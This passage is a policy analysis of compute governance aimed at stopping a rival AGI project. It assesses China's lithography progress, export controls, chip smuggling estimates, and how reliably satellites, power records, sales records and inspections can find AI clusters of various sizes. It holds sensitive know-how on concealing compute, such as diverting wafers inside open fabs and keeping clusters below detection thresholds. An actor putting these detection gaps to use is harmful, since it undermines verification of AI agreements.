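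Other differences point to a later date. ASML could refine its machines with the world's best chipmakers, while Chinese fabs have avoided domestic machines whenever they could buy ASML's. SMEE has sold almost none of its 90 nm machines. China's suppliers are also weaker. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before EUV existed, but Chinese firms hold less than 1 per cent of their home market for the photoresists used with DUV, let alone those used with EUV.

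The most important unknown is how much AI would help. Low and colleagues expect it to speed up software, simulation and the analysis of experiments, while physical tests remain a bottleneck. They do not estimate the size of the effect, and it can't be inferred from ASML's history because ASML had no such help. If AI is about to transform research, which is one reason to fear a rival AGI, it could also make toolmaking faster than it was at ASML.

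Earlier dates often refer to an easier milestone than volume production. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Low and colleagues point out that ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, so China could meet Patel's 2030 date and still be a decade from volume production. The Chinese government wants chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, but sources who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

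### From prototype to volume production

The first real test of the DUV forecast came a month after Low and colleagues published it. DIGITIMES's article *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion DUV machines in July 2026. The state-owned company had taken in engineers from SMEE and its younger rival Yuliangsheng. Tom's Hardware reports that the machines can print 28 nm chips in single exposures and 7 nm chips by multipatterning. No one has published their speed or overlay accuracy, and Chinese fabs are still checking whether the machines work on a production line.

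The delivery changes the forecast only slightly. Low and colleagues already knew that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine, and they expected the 2027 version to resemble a model that ASML shipped in 2009. If the July machines have already reached that level, ASML's historical timeline would put 7 nm production between 2032 and 2035, a year earlier than the corresponding rows of the table. Aishengna planned to make only about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes roughly 130 immersion machines a year. Many components still come from Japan, and late deliveries limited production in 2026. A blocker with influence over the Japanese government could therefore still slow China's production of these machines.

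EUV is much further off. A prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since early 2025, but by July 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt light source, which the company says is 90 per cent domestic. That source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production sources.

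Light power matters because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. If speed falls in proportion to power, a 15-watt source would cut the 220 wafers an hour of ASML's standard machine to between five and six. The gap widens further if ASML's machine runs 90 per cent of the time and the prototype only half the time. ASML's machine would then expose about 4,750 wafers a day and the prototype 66, and a finished chip needs many exposures.

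A machine can reach high output for a day years before it is ready for volume production. In February 2015, TSMC exposed more than 1,000 wafers in 24 hours on an ASML machine with a source of about 90 watts, close to the Harbin group's figure. Commercial production was still four years away, partly because the machines could not sustain that output. TSMC also had a complete machine, while the Harbin and Langdao Silex devices are only light sources, without the optics and moving stages.

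South Korean specialists are more pessimistic than Low and colleagues. They doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years, according to Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. A Seoul National University professor adds that state-funded projects have to show results. The prototypes may still be real, but these motives are good reasons to ignore announcements and count working wafers from Chinese fabs, as Low and colleagues recommend.

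### Cutting off the older machines

The MATCH Act, the American bill that the Dutch government opposes, would exploit China's dependence on ASML's DUV machines. According to Senator Ricketts's office (2026), the original version would ban selling or servicing equipment that China can't make itself, such as immersion DUV machines. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching controls before Washington acted alone. The bill would also cut off all foreign equipment and technical support to the plants of five named Chinese firms, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT.

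Congress has since softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being forbidden to do so. In early December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill, which was not yet law, to the annual defence package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's own toolmaking (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in this argument, since China accounts for about 20 per cent of its sales. China also already requires new fab capacity to get at least half of its equipment from domestic firms, so much of the incentive exists without the act. But Dassen has a point about DUV machines, because Chinese fabs avoided domestic ones for years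 when they could buy better ones from ASML, and a ban would take away that choice. Restrictions would therefore reduce China's output in the next few years and might help its toolmakers later. They suit a blocker who needs to get through a short dangerous period better than one who has to hold out for decades.

### Would older factories do?

A rival who can't get 5 nm chips could use a larger number of older ones. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and power ratings for four generations of its data-centre chips to show roughly how many older chips would match 10,000 H100s. The wafer counts assume that every chip works.

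| Process | Chip | Speed per watt (H100 = 100) | Speed per wafer (H100 = 100) | Chips needed | Power of the chips | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm class | H100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 7 MW | 160 |
| 7 nm | A100 | 55 | 31 | 31,700 | 13 MW | 510 |
| 12 nm, close to 14 nm | V100 | 29 | 13 | 79,100 | 24 MW | 1,260 |
| 28 nm | M40 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 million | 350 MW | 15,700 |

For example, an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a V100 performs 125 trillion, so matching one H100 takes 7.9 V100s. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 79,100 V100s, which draw 24 megawatts at 300 watts each. Servers and network equipment nearly double the power in every row, so the V100 cluster would need about 42 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so matching 10,000 B200s would take 2.3 times as many old chips.

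The 28 nm row exaggerates the difference between factories, because the M40 has no matrix units and its listed speed is for 32-bit arithmetic. Google's first AI chip, the TPU, was also made at 28 nm but was designed for neural networks. About 215,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s on 8-bit arithmetic and draw only 16 megawatts. They could run models but not train them, and their memory would be far too slow for today's large models. A modern training chip made at 28 nm would fall between the M40 and the TPU.

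Older factories could therefore supply enough processors for a dangerous project. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month at 14 nm could make the 79,100 chips in about four days, even if half of them failed. Many more factories can make 14 nm and 28 nm chips than 5 nm ones, so closing the 5 nm plants would not be enough to prevent one.

Networking and memory would be harder to provide than the processors. A training run spread over eight times as many chips loses more time to communication, and the cluster is bigger and easier to find. Each V100 has four stacks of HBM, so the older cluster would need about 316,000 stacks, against 50,000 for the H100s. The stacks could be an older, simpler type, but inspectors who count memory would have more of them to detect.

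By the same arithmetic, China's first domestic DUV machines look more important than they do in a comparison with ASML. Suppose that each of the five exposes 100 wafers an hour, works half the time, and has to expose each 7 nm wafer 60 times. Together they would finish 100 wafers a day. With 62 chips of the A100's size on a wafer and a yield of only 10 per cent, they would make 620 working chips a day and take about seven weeks to make the 31,700 in the table. These are guesses, and the machines' overlay may be too poor to make any 7 nm chips. But a single forbidden project could get enough chips from output too low to keep a commercial chipmaker in business. The commercial milestones that Low and colleagues forecast are therefore probably later than the date a blocker should worry about.

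### Other ways to print a chip

A rival could also try to avoid ASML's technology. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, in which tightly bunched electrons would circle a ring 100 to 150 metres around and radiate together. According to Low and colleagues, the project has reportedly received money for a test site. The American company xLight is working on a different accelerator that would feed light to ASML's machines. Both approaches replace the light source but still need EUV optics, masks and resists. Substrate, another American company, hopes to build a complete X-ray lithography system. Low and colleagues consider all three efforts early and very uncertain.

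Two older lithography methods deserve more attention from a blocker because they already work on a small scale. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned stamp into the resist and needs no EUV light. Canon delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024, but defects and alignment problems have kept the method out of advanced processor production. Electron-beam machines draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask. A single beam can take days to cover one layer, which is too slow for commercial production. Machines with many beams are faster, and mask makers already use them. A secret project that needed only a few dozen wafers might accept the wait, so a blocker would also have to track electron-beam machines.

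### Could someone hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab can't produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. They do not work out a minimum size, but the judgement is plausible for 5 nm chips. A secret fab would need its own EUV machine, and ASML can account for every one. It would also need tools for hundreds of other steps, a steady supply of chemicals and parts, and engineers who had done the work before.

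The case is weaker for older chips. A 14 nm pilot line that finished 100 wafers a week with a yield of 50 per cent could supply the 79,100 chips in about six months. It would still need a full set of tools, but a state might already own them. The Shenzhen project also suggests that a state can keep a large effort fairly quiet. More than 3,000 researchers are said to work across the wider programme, but Reuters reported on the project's prototype only in December 2025, most of a year after engineers completed it. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

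A state could hide chip production more easily in an openly operating factory than in a secret one. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers of ordinary 14 nm chips a month could make the same 79,100 chips in about a year by diverting 1 per cent of its wafers, assuming a 50 per cent yield. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, so inspectors would have to check masks and wafer counts at older plants that now make chips for cars and televisions. There are far more of these plants than advanced fabs.

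Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs become feasible as the computation needed for a dangerous system falls. But they expect controls on data centres to fail first, because a fab of any useful size is larger and easier to detect than the data centre that would house its chips.

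## How much AI hardware is already installed, and how much of it can be found?

Closing every chip factory would not remove the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in use, based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch linked 15.7 million of them to an owner and separately identified data centres that hold 15 per cent of the total. Those figures show roughly how much a search of public sources can find, but they are already out of date and easy to misread.

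### How large the stock is

The 20.2 million matches Epoch's world total for March 2026, which counts H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips can be quite different. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers delivered about 1.75 million AI chips in the first quarter of 2024, with the computing power of 925,000 H100s, because many were small chips that Google and Amazon had designed for themselves. Newer chips can be more powerful than an H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could therefore mean 80 chips of one Google model from 2023 or seven of a recent one.

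The world's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it has kept growing at that rate since March, it reached about 38 million H100-equivalents by the end of November. Each month after that would add about 3 million H100-equivalents to what anyone trying to stop a rival AGI would have to find.

Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 Epoch's list had grown to more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of deployed computing power. These two figures are inconsistent with the trend, since they imply a world total of 44 million and the trend gives about 28 million for July. The most likely explanation is that the 12 million includes chips planned for sites still under construction. By 18 November the list had 96 sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.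 A small research group using public sources has therefore located perhaps a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

### Owners and addresses

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips from financial data, not by tracking the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue between companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the results show who controls the chips, not who uses them or where they are. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's, and an American company's chips may be in another country.

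Knowing who owns the hardware is still very useful to a government, which can order a company such as Microsoft to list its sites. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Customs records give a rough idea of where the hardware is. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Anyone trying to stop a rival AGI could therefore search most of the installed hardware under one country's laws if the US government cooperated.

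Epoch could not link 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million are in Chinese hands, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

That bound is fairly uncertain, because the production totals are estimates too. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for Nvidia's sales of H100s and the closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 676,000 to 930,000, a range of about 250,000 chips. Nvidia's own accounts would show how many it sold, but not whether the buyers still have them. Epoch's figure for China, for example, leaves out smuggled chips.

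### Most of the chips are in few places

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on the world's large AI clusters. Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to these data, a curve in which a few very large items hold most of the total and small ones are far more numerous. In such a distribution, the number of clusters above a given size follows

number of clusters larger than s ∝ 1 ÷ s^α

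where a smaller α means that the largest clusters hold more of the chips. The table shows what this looks like for a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents if the largest cluster has a million and α is 0.5. Both values are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not the ones Scher and colleagues fitted.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Number of clusters | H100-equivalents in them |
|---|---|---|
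| Above 10,000 | 180 | 18 million |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 430 | 1.4 million |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1,370 | 430,000 |
| 16 to 100 | 3,000 | 120,000 |

In this example, the 180 largest sites hold 90 per cent of the computing power. Finding nearly all of the remaining 10 per cent means finding another 4,800 sites, which are smaller and harder to recognise. The 16-to-100 group makes up 60 per cent of all sites but holds less than 1 per cent of the chips.

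The real stock may be more spread out than in the example, where the 43 largest clusters hold 68 per cent of the computing power. Epoch's list of more than 60 large sites accounts for only about 27 per cent. Either the list is missing many large sites or smaller ones hold more of the chips than in the example. Barnett (2026) accepts in *The Closing Window* that most computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but expects the absolute number of chips elsewhere to grow unless governments intervene.

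### At what size each method stops working

Owners know where their chips are, so the easiest way to find a cluster is to require its owner to report it. This works for clusters of any size, but only if their owners comply. The reports also help authorities find owners who don't comply, because they can compare the number of chips declared with the number sold.

For that comparison they need sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues rate these records as very useful in a domestic search for clusters of about 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but less dependable for smaller ones. A missing order for 10,000 chips stands out in a supplier's accounts, but it may be impossible to trace a few dozen chips that a company bought three years ago and resold when it closed.

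Satellites can find large data centres without help from the owner or the host country. The practical lower limit is about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100s, mainly because smaller facilities can use less conspicuous cooling. A 10-megawatt facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is suspicious. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

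The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, coming from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this one analysis cannot establish the smallest site satellites could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching whole countries.

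The limit depends on electrical power, so more efficient chips raise it in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, but is 2.3 times as fast, so a 10-megawatt site full of B200s would hold roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Utilities can easily see a constant load of 10 megawatts. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified also have such loads, but inspectors could visit them all. About 100 H100s draw 100 kilowatts, and the United States has millions of commercial customers of comparable size, which is too many to inspect.

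Aircraft can photograph a building in much more detail than satellites can, but only from the outside and only with permission to fly over it. Sensors near a suspected site can confirm the suspicion by picking up the vibration of its cooling equipment, but they are no use for searching a whole country.

Inspectors can tell whether a building is a data centre as soon as they enter it. Inspections therefore work well down to about 100 H100-equivalents, and sometimes below, if something else has led inspectors to the right building. For the smallest clusters, that lead is most likely to come from someone who knows about them. Researchers, technicians, suppliers and cooling installers all help build or run a data centre, and any of them could report an undeclared site. But smaller facilities employ fewer people, and a cluster of 16 H100s might have only one or two who understand what it is.

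The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It reach a similar overall judgement. According to the notes, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too, but it is unclear how easily those with 1,000 could be found, and the search would likely become quite difficult below 100.

### A two-year schedule

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would require owners to report their clusters at the start and the authorities to work down from the largest. The table combines this schedule with the methods Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for a search within a country. The run times assume the speed and utilisation used for the draft's 16-chip limit.

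| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Most useful methods | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reporting, sales records, satellites, inspections, interviews | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Reporting, inspections, interviews, buying chips back, undercover operations, watching the black market | 117 days | Day 100 |
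| 16 | 16 kW | Reporting, buying chips back, undercover operations, watching the black market | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines closely match the time a forbidden run would take on a cluster at each size threshold. A run started on the first day with exactly 1,000 H100s would take 12 days, and the authorities are supposed to find the cluster by day 10. Clusters just below each threshold, however, could finish well before their deadlines. One with 9,000 H100s could finish in 31 hours, but the authorities have until day 10 to find it. One with 900 would need 13 days, and they have until day 100. This gap matters only for owners who ignore the duty to report, but the search is meant to find those owners. To close it, the authorities would have to find every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents within about a day, including many at sites too small for satellites to recognise.

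Even the existing day 1 target can be met only if most of the work is done beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A hundred teams, each inspecting one site a day, would need up to two weeks to visit them all. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. That seems realistic in the United States, where a few companies own most of the chips and could supply the chips' locations within hours. Feasibility in China is harder to judge. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little information is public.

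The day 100 target is achievable for owners who cooperate. By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, so 300 teams could visit all of them in 100 days. But the estimate includes only buildings that somebody has already identified as data centres, so it would miss an undeclared cluster of 100 H100s in an ordinary office or warehouse.

The year 2 target looks unrealistic if it means finding everything. A standard server with eight B200s has about 18 H100-equivalents, so the authorities would have to account for single machines. For clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues rate only reporting, buy-back programmes, undercover work and black-market monitoring as very useful within a country. They don't expect to register clusters smaller than 16 H100-equivalents.

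Moving chips from clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to secure facilities also takes longer than finding them. The notes on If Anyone Builds It warn that governments may first have to build more space for these chips. They suggest a slower alternative schedule, with ten days to declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This schedule would suit inspectors better but give states more time to hide chips.

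The notes compare this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The comparison supports a schedule that starts with what inspectors can verify. It is a weaker argument for leaving small clusters alone, because the signatories could tolerate underground tests, and Scher and colleagues do not think anyone could tolerate a secret superintelligence.

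### Military and intelligence sites

All of this assumes that the government wants to find the chips in its country, but the hardest clusters to verify belong to governments. Barnett points out that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. Even a government that has declared all its chips must be able to convince its rivals that it has.

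The United States and China would each want evidence that does not depend on the other's word. Satellites can provide some of it for the largest sites, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors could find out, and the draft agreement lets a country request an inspection of a suspected site. But inspectors inside a rival's military facility might learn other secrets. If the host government turned them away, the other country could not tell whether the host was protecting those secrets or breaking the agreement.

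Scher and colleagues expect sales records to help here, because even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable suppliers at some point. They also think whistleblowers would be more useful for checking on another country than for a domestic search. A secret state project involves many people, and in a world that had agreed to ban superintelligence, some of them would presumably be worried about it.

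The United States, however, has better records than China. American companies know much of what they have sold to China, apart from diverted chips, though they know little about what Huawei has supplied. China would have to rely on American companies and officials for most of its information about American chips, and it would have more chips to check. If the stock is now 38 million H100-equivalents and 72 per cent of it is in the United States, 1 per cent of the American share is about 270,000. Chinese officials could mistake an accounting error that American officials considered small for a secret AGI project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse this problem and assume that each country carries out the controls properly.

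### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide control of hardware into three tasks: preventing chips in monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that every new chip goes into such a facility, and finding existing chips outside them. A blocker has to succeed at all three. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how each task becomes harder as the computation needed for a dangerous system falls.

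Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but still works, because inspectors watch each facility directly and can cut its power if they are in doubt. Tracking new chips also remains possible while only a few factories make them, and in the worst case governments can halt production. Searching for hidden chips, however, gets harder as sites get smaller. A project that needs a tenth as many chips uses a tenth as much power, employs fewer people and fits into many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching will be the first of the three methods to fail. They expect searchers to find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000.

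How serious this is depends on the limit the blocker is trying to enforce. The laxest plans set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed that, so a search that found every larger cluster would leave little room to cheat. The same cluster would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in 28 hours. To enforce that limit, a blocker has to rely mainly on records and informants to find clusters more than 600 times smaller than the ones satellites can reliably detect.

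If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock stops growing, so the authorities need to find it only once. Otherwise, they would be searching for a stock that has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, which is a good reason to start with the factories even if the search for old chips is bound to be incomplete.

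## Do smuggled and stockpiled chips defeat control of supply?

Four years of US efforts to keep its best AI chips out of China show how control of new chips works in practice. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power into China. That amount leaves China well behind in a commercial race, but it is several hundred times the computing power of 1,000 H100s, which could break the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days.

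### Four years of changing rules

American policy has tightened since 2022, but with several reversals. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule; the Federal Register (2026), which printed the January 2026 rule; and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China |
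| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover more chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restrictions, after which China restricts H20 imports itself |
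| January 2026 | Licences for some advanced chips, with sales to China of at most half the US volume |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, licences for five more countries, formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Much of China's supply was therefore legal. Before the October 2023 rules, Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of the slower chips Nvidia made for them, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They later bought almost $18 billion of H20s. Nobody has yet tested a complete embargo, so the evidence mostly shows how many chips escape when a government forbids some sales and allows others.

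### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined them. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legal trade. Epoch lowers this figure because some of the chips may never have reached China, raises it to account for undetected smuggling, and arrives at 530,000. The second starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles per year (204 to 12,000 in most periods), adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and arrives at 700,000.

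Both calculations depend on guesses. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing power is detected, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch then averages the two results, which gives a narrower interval than either method alone. Averaging cancels some of the error only if the two methods' errors are unrelated.

Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. The larger concerns servers worth $2.5 billion from the American manufacturer Super Micro. A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, but the company's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, according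 to press reports cited by Epoch. The Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it is cooperating and has hired a law firm to count its chips (Evertiq, 2026, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*). If most of the missing 50,000 are found, the estimate of diverted chips will have to come down.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch used part of the CNAS method.

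Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case. That fits an overall total of several hundred thousand, though statistical errors could explain some of the difference.

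Searches of individual records have turned up far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched Chinese procurement documents and Southeast Asian trade data and found that universities and institutes had bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS thinks these figures are almost certainly an undercount.

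Prosecutors have become more active. By November 2026 they had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes one of the later arrests, of a technology company's owner. But investigations are slow. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company only in June 2025. This may be fast enough to deter commercial smugglers, but it's much too slow to stop a forbidden run that takes only a day or two.

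A coalition that included China would probably lose fewer chips to smuggling, because Chinese police would look for smuggled hardware instead of tolerating an open market in it. This would not help if the Chinese government itself were hiding the chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can also rent chips abroad. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use restricted chips in other countries, and none of the smuggling estimates include this use. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build models there and take them home.

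*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese companies could have been using at most that many, and were probably using far fewer. The upper limit is almost 14 times Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The rule also applies when a data centre later changes what it does with the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.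 To limit diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. Under the assumptions used for the MIRI draft, that many would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The rule may be strict enough to hold back a company that needs 100,000 chips, but enforcing the MIRI limit would require a far lower threshold or checks on what customers are computing. The rule also relies on exporters knowing who the real customer is.

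Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because the data centre's owner knows where they are and can cut off a customer within minutes. But the owner can't take back a finished model that the customer has already copied.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch also found that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

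Critics say the controls backfired. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek built advanced models despite them, and that Huawei is now rebuilding China's whole chip supply chain. According to Epoch AI, Huawei became China's largest source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's sales. The Cairo Review also blames the controls for Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports and for blocking cooperation on AI safety. The loss of cooperation matters to anyone planning a coalition, because China is the country whose help it most needs.

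Both readings can be true, because controls can reduce the number of chips a country has now and also give it stronger reasons to make its own and use them efficiently. Nobody can measure how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the controls, since every developer saves money by using less computation. Huawei leads within China partly because Nvidia is absent, and Huawei's output is still small by world standards.

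For someone trying to prevent a rival AGI, a country's total number of chips matters less than how many one project can assemble. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States, but judged that China could still concentrate enough of them to match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. It expects a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic chips to be insufficient in the long run, when a single leading model may need millions.

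That long-run advantage exists only while the leaders keep building larger models. If an agreement stops them, the number of chips needed to match them also stops rising, and a collection of smuggled chips that would soon have been too small stays large enough.

### What a hidden stockpile could do

An H100 working at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Over a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, 10,000 of them would perform

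10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues list training estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025. Developers of the strongest models rarely publish such figures, so the table also includes a hypothetical run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, in which a cluster of 100,000 H100s trains one model for three months.

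| Hidden H100s | FLOP in a year | Time to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training | Time to match the 100,000-chip run | Share of the March 2026 world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 47 days | 25 years | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 4.7 days | 2.5 years | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^27 | 11 hours | 3 months | 0.5% |

So a project with 10,000 hidden chips could train dozens of models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 every year, but it would need years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and the leading clusters have grown since then. Whether the stockpile is dangerous depends on how much training compute a dangerous system needs.

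Ten thousand H100s are only 1.5 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers probably moved. But the smuggled chips belong to many buyers, some of whom ordered only a few dozen. To use them for a single large run, someone would have to collect them, house them together and connect them with fast links, which would make discovery more likely. A government could do this more easily than a criminal network.

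### Does new production make old chips irrelevant?

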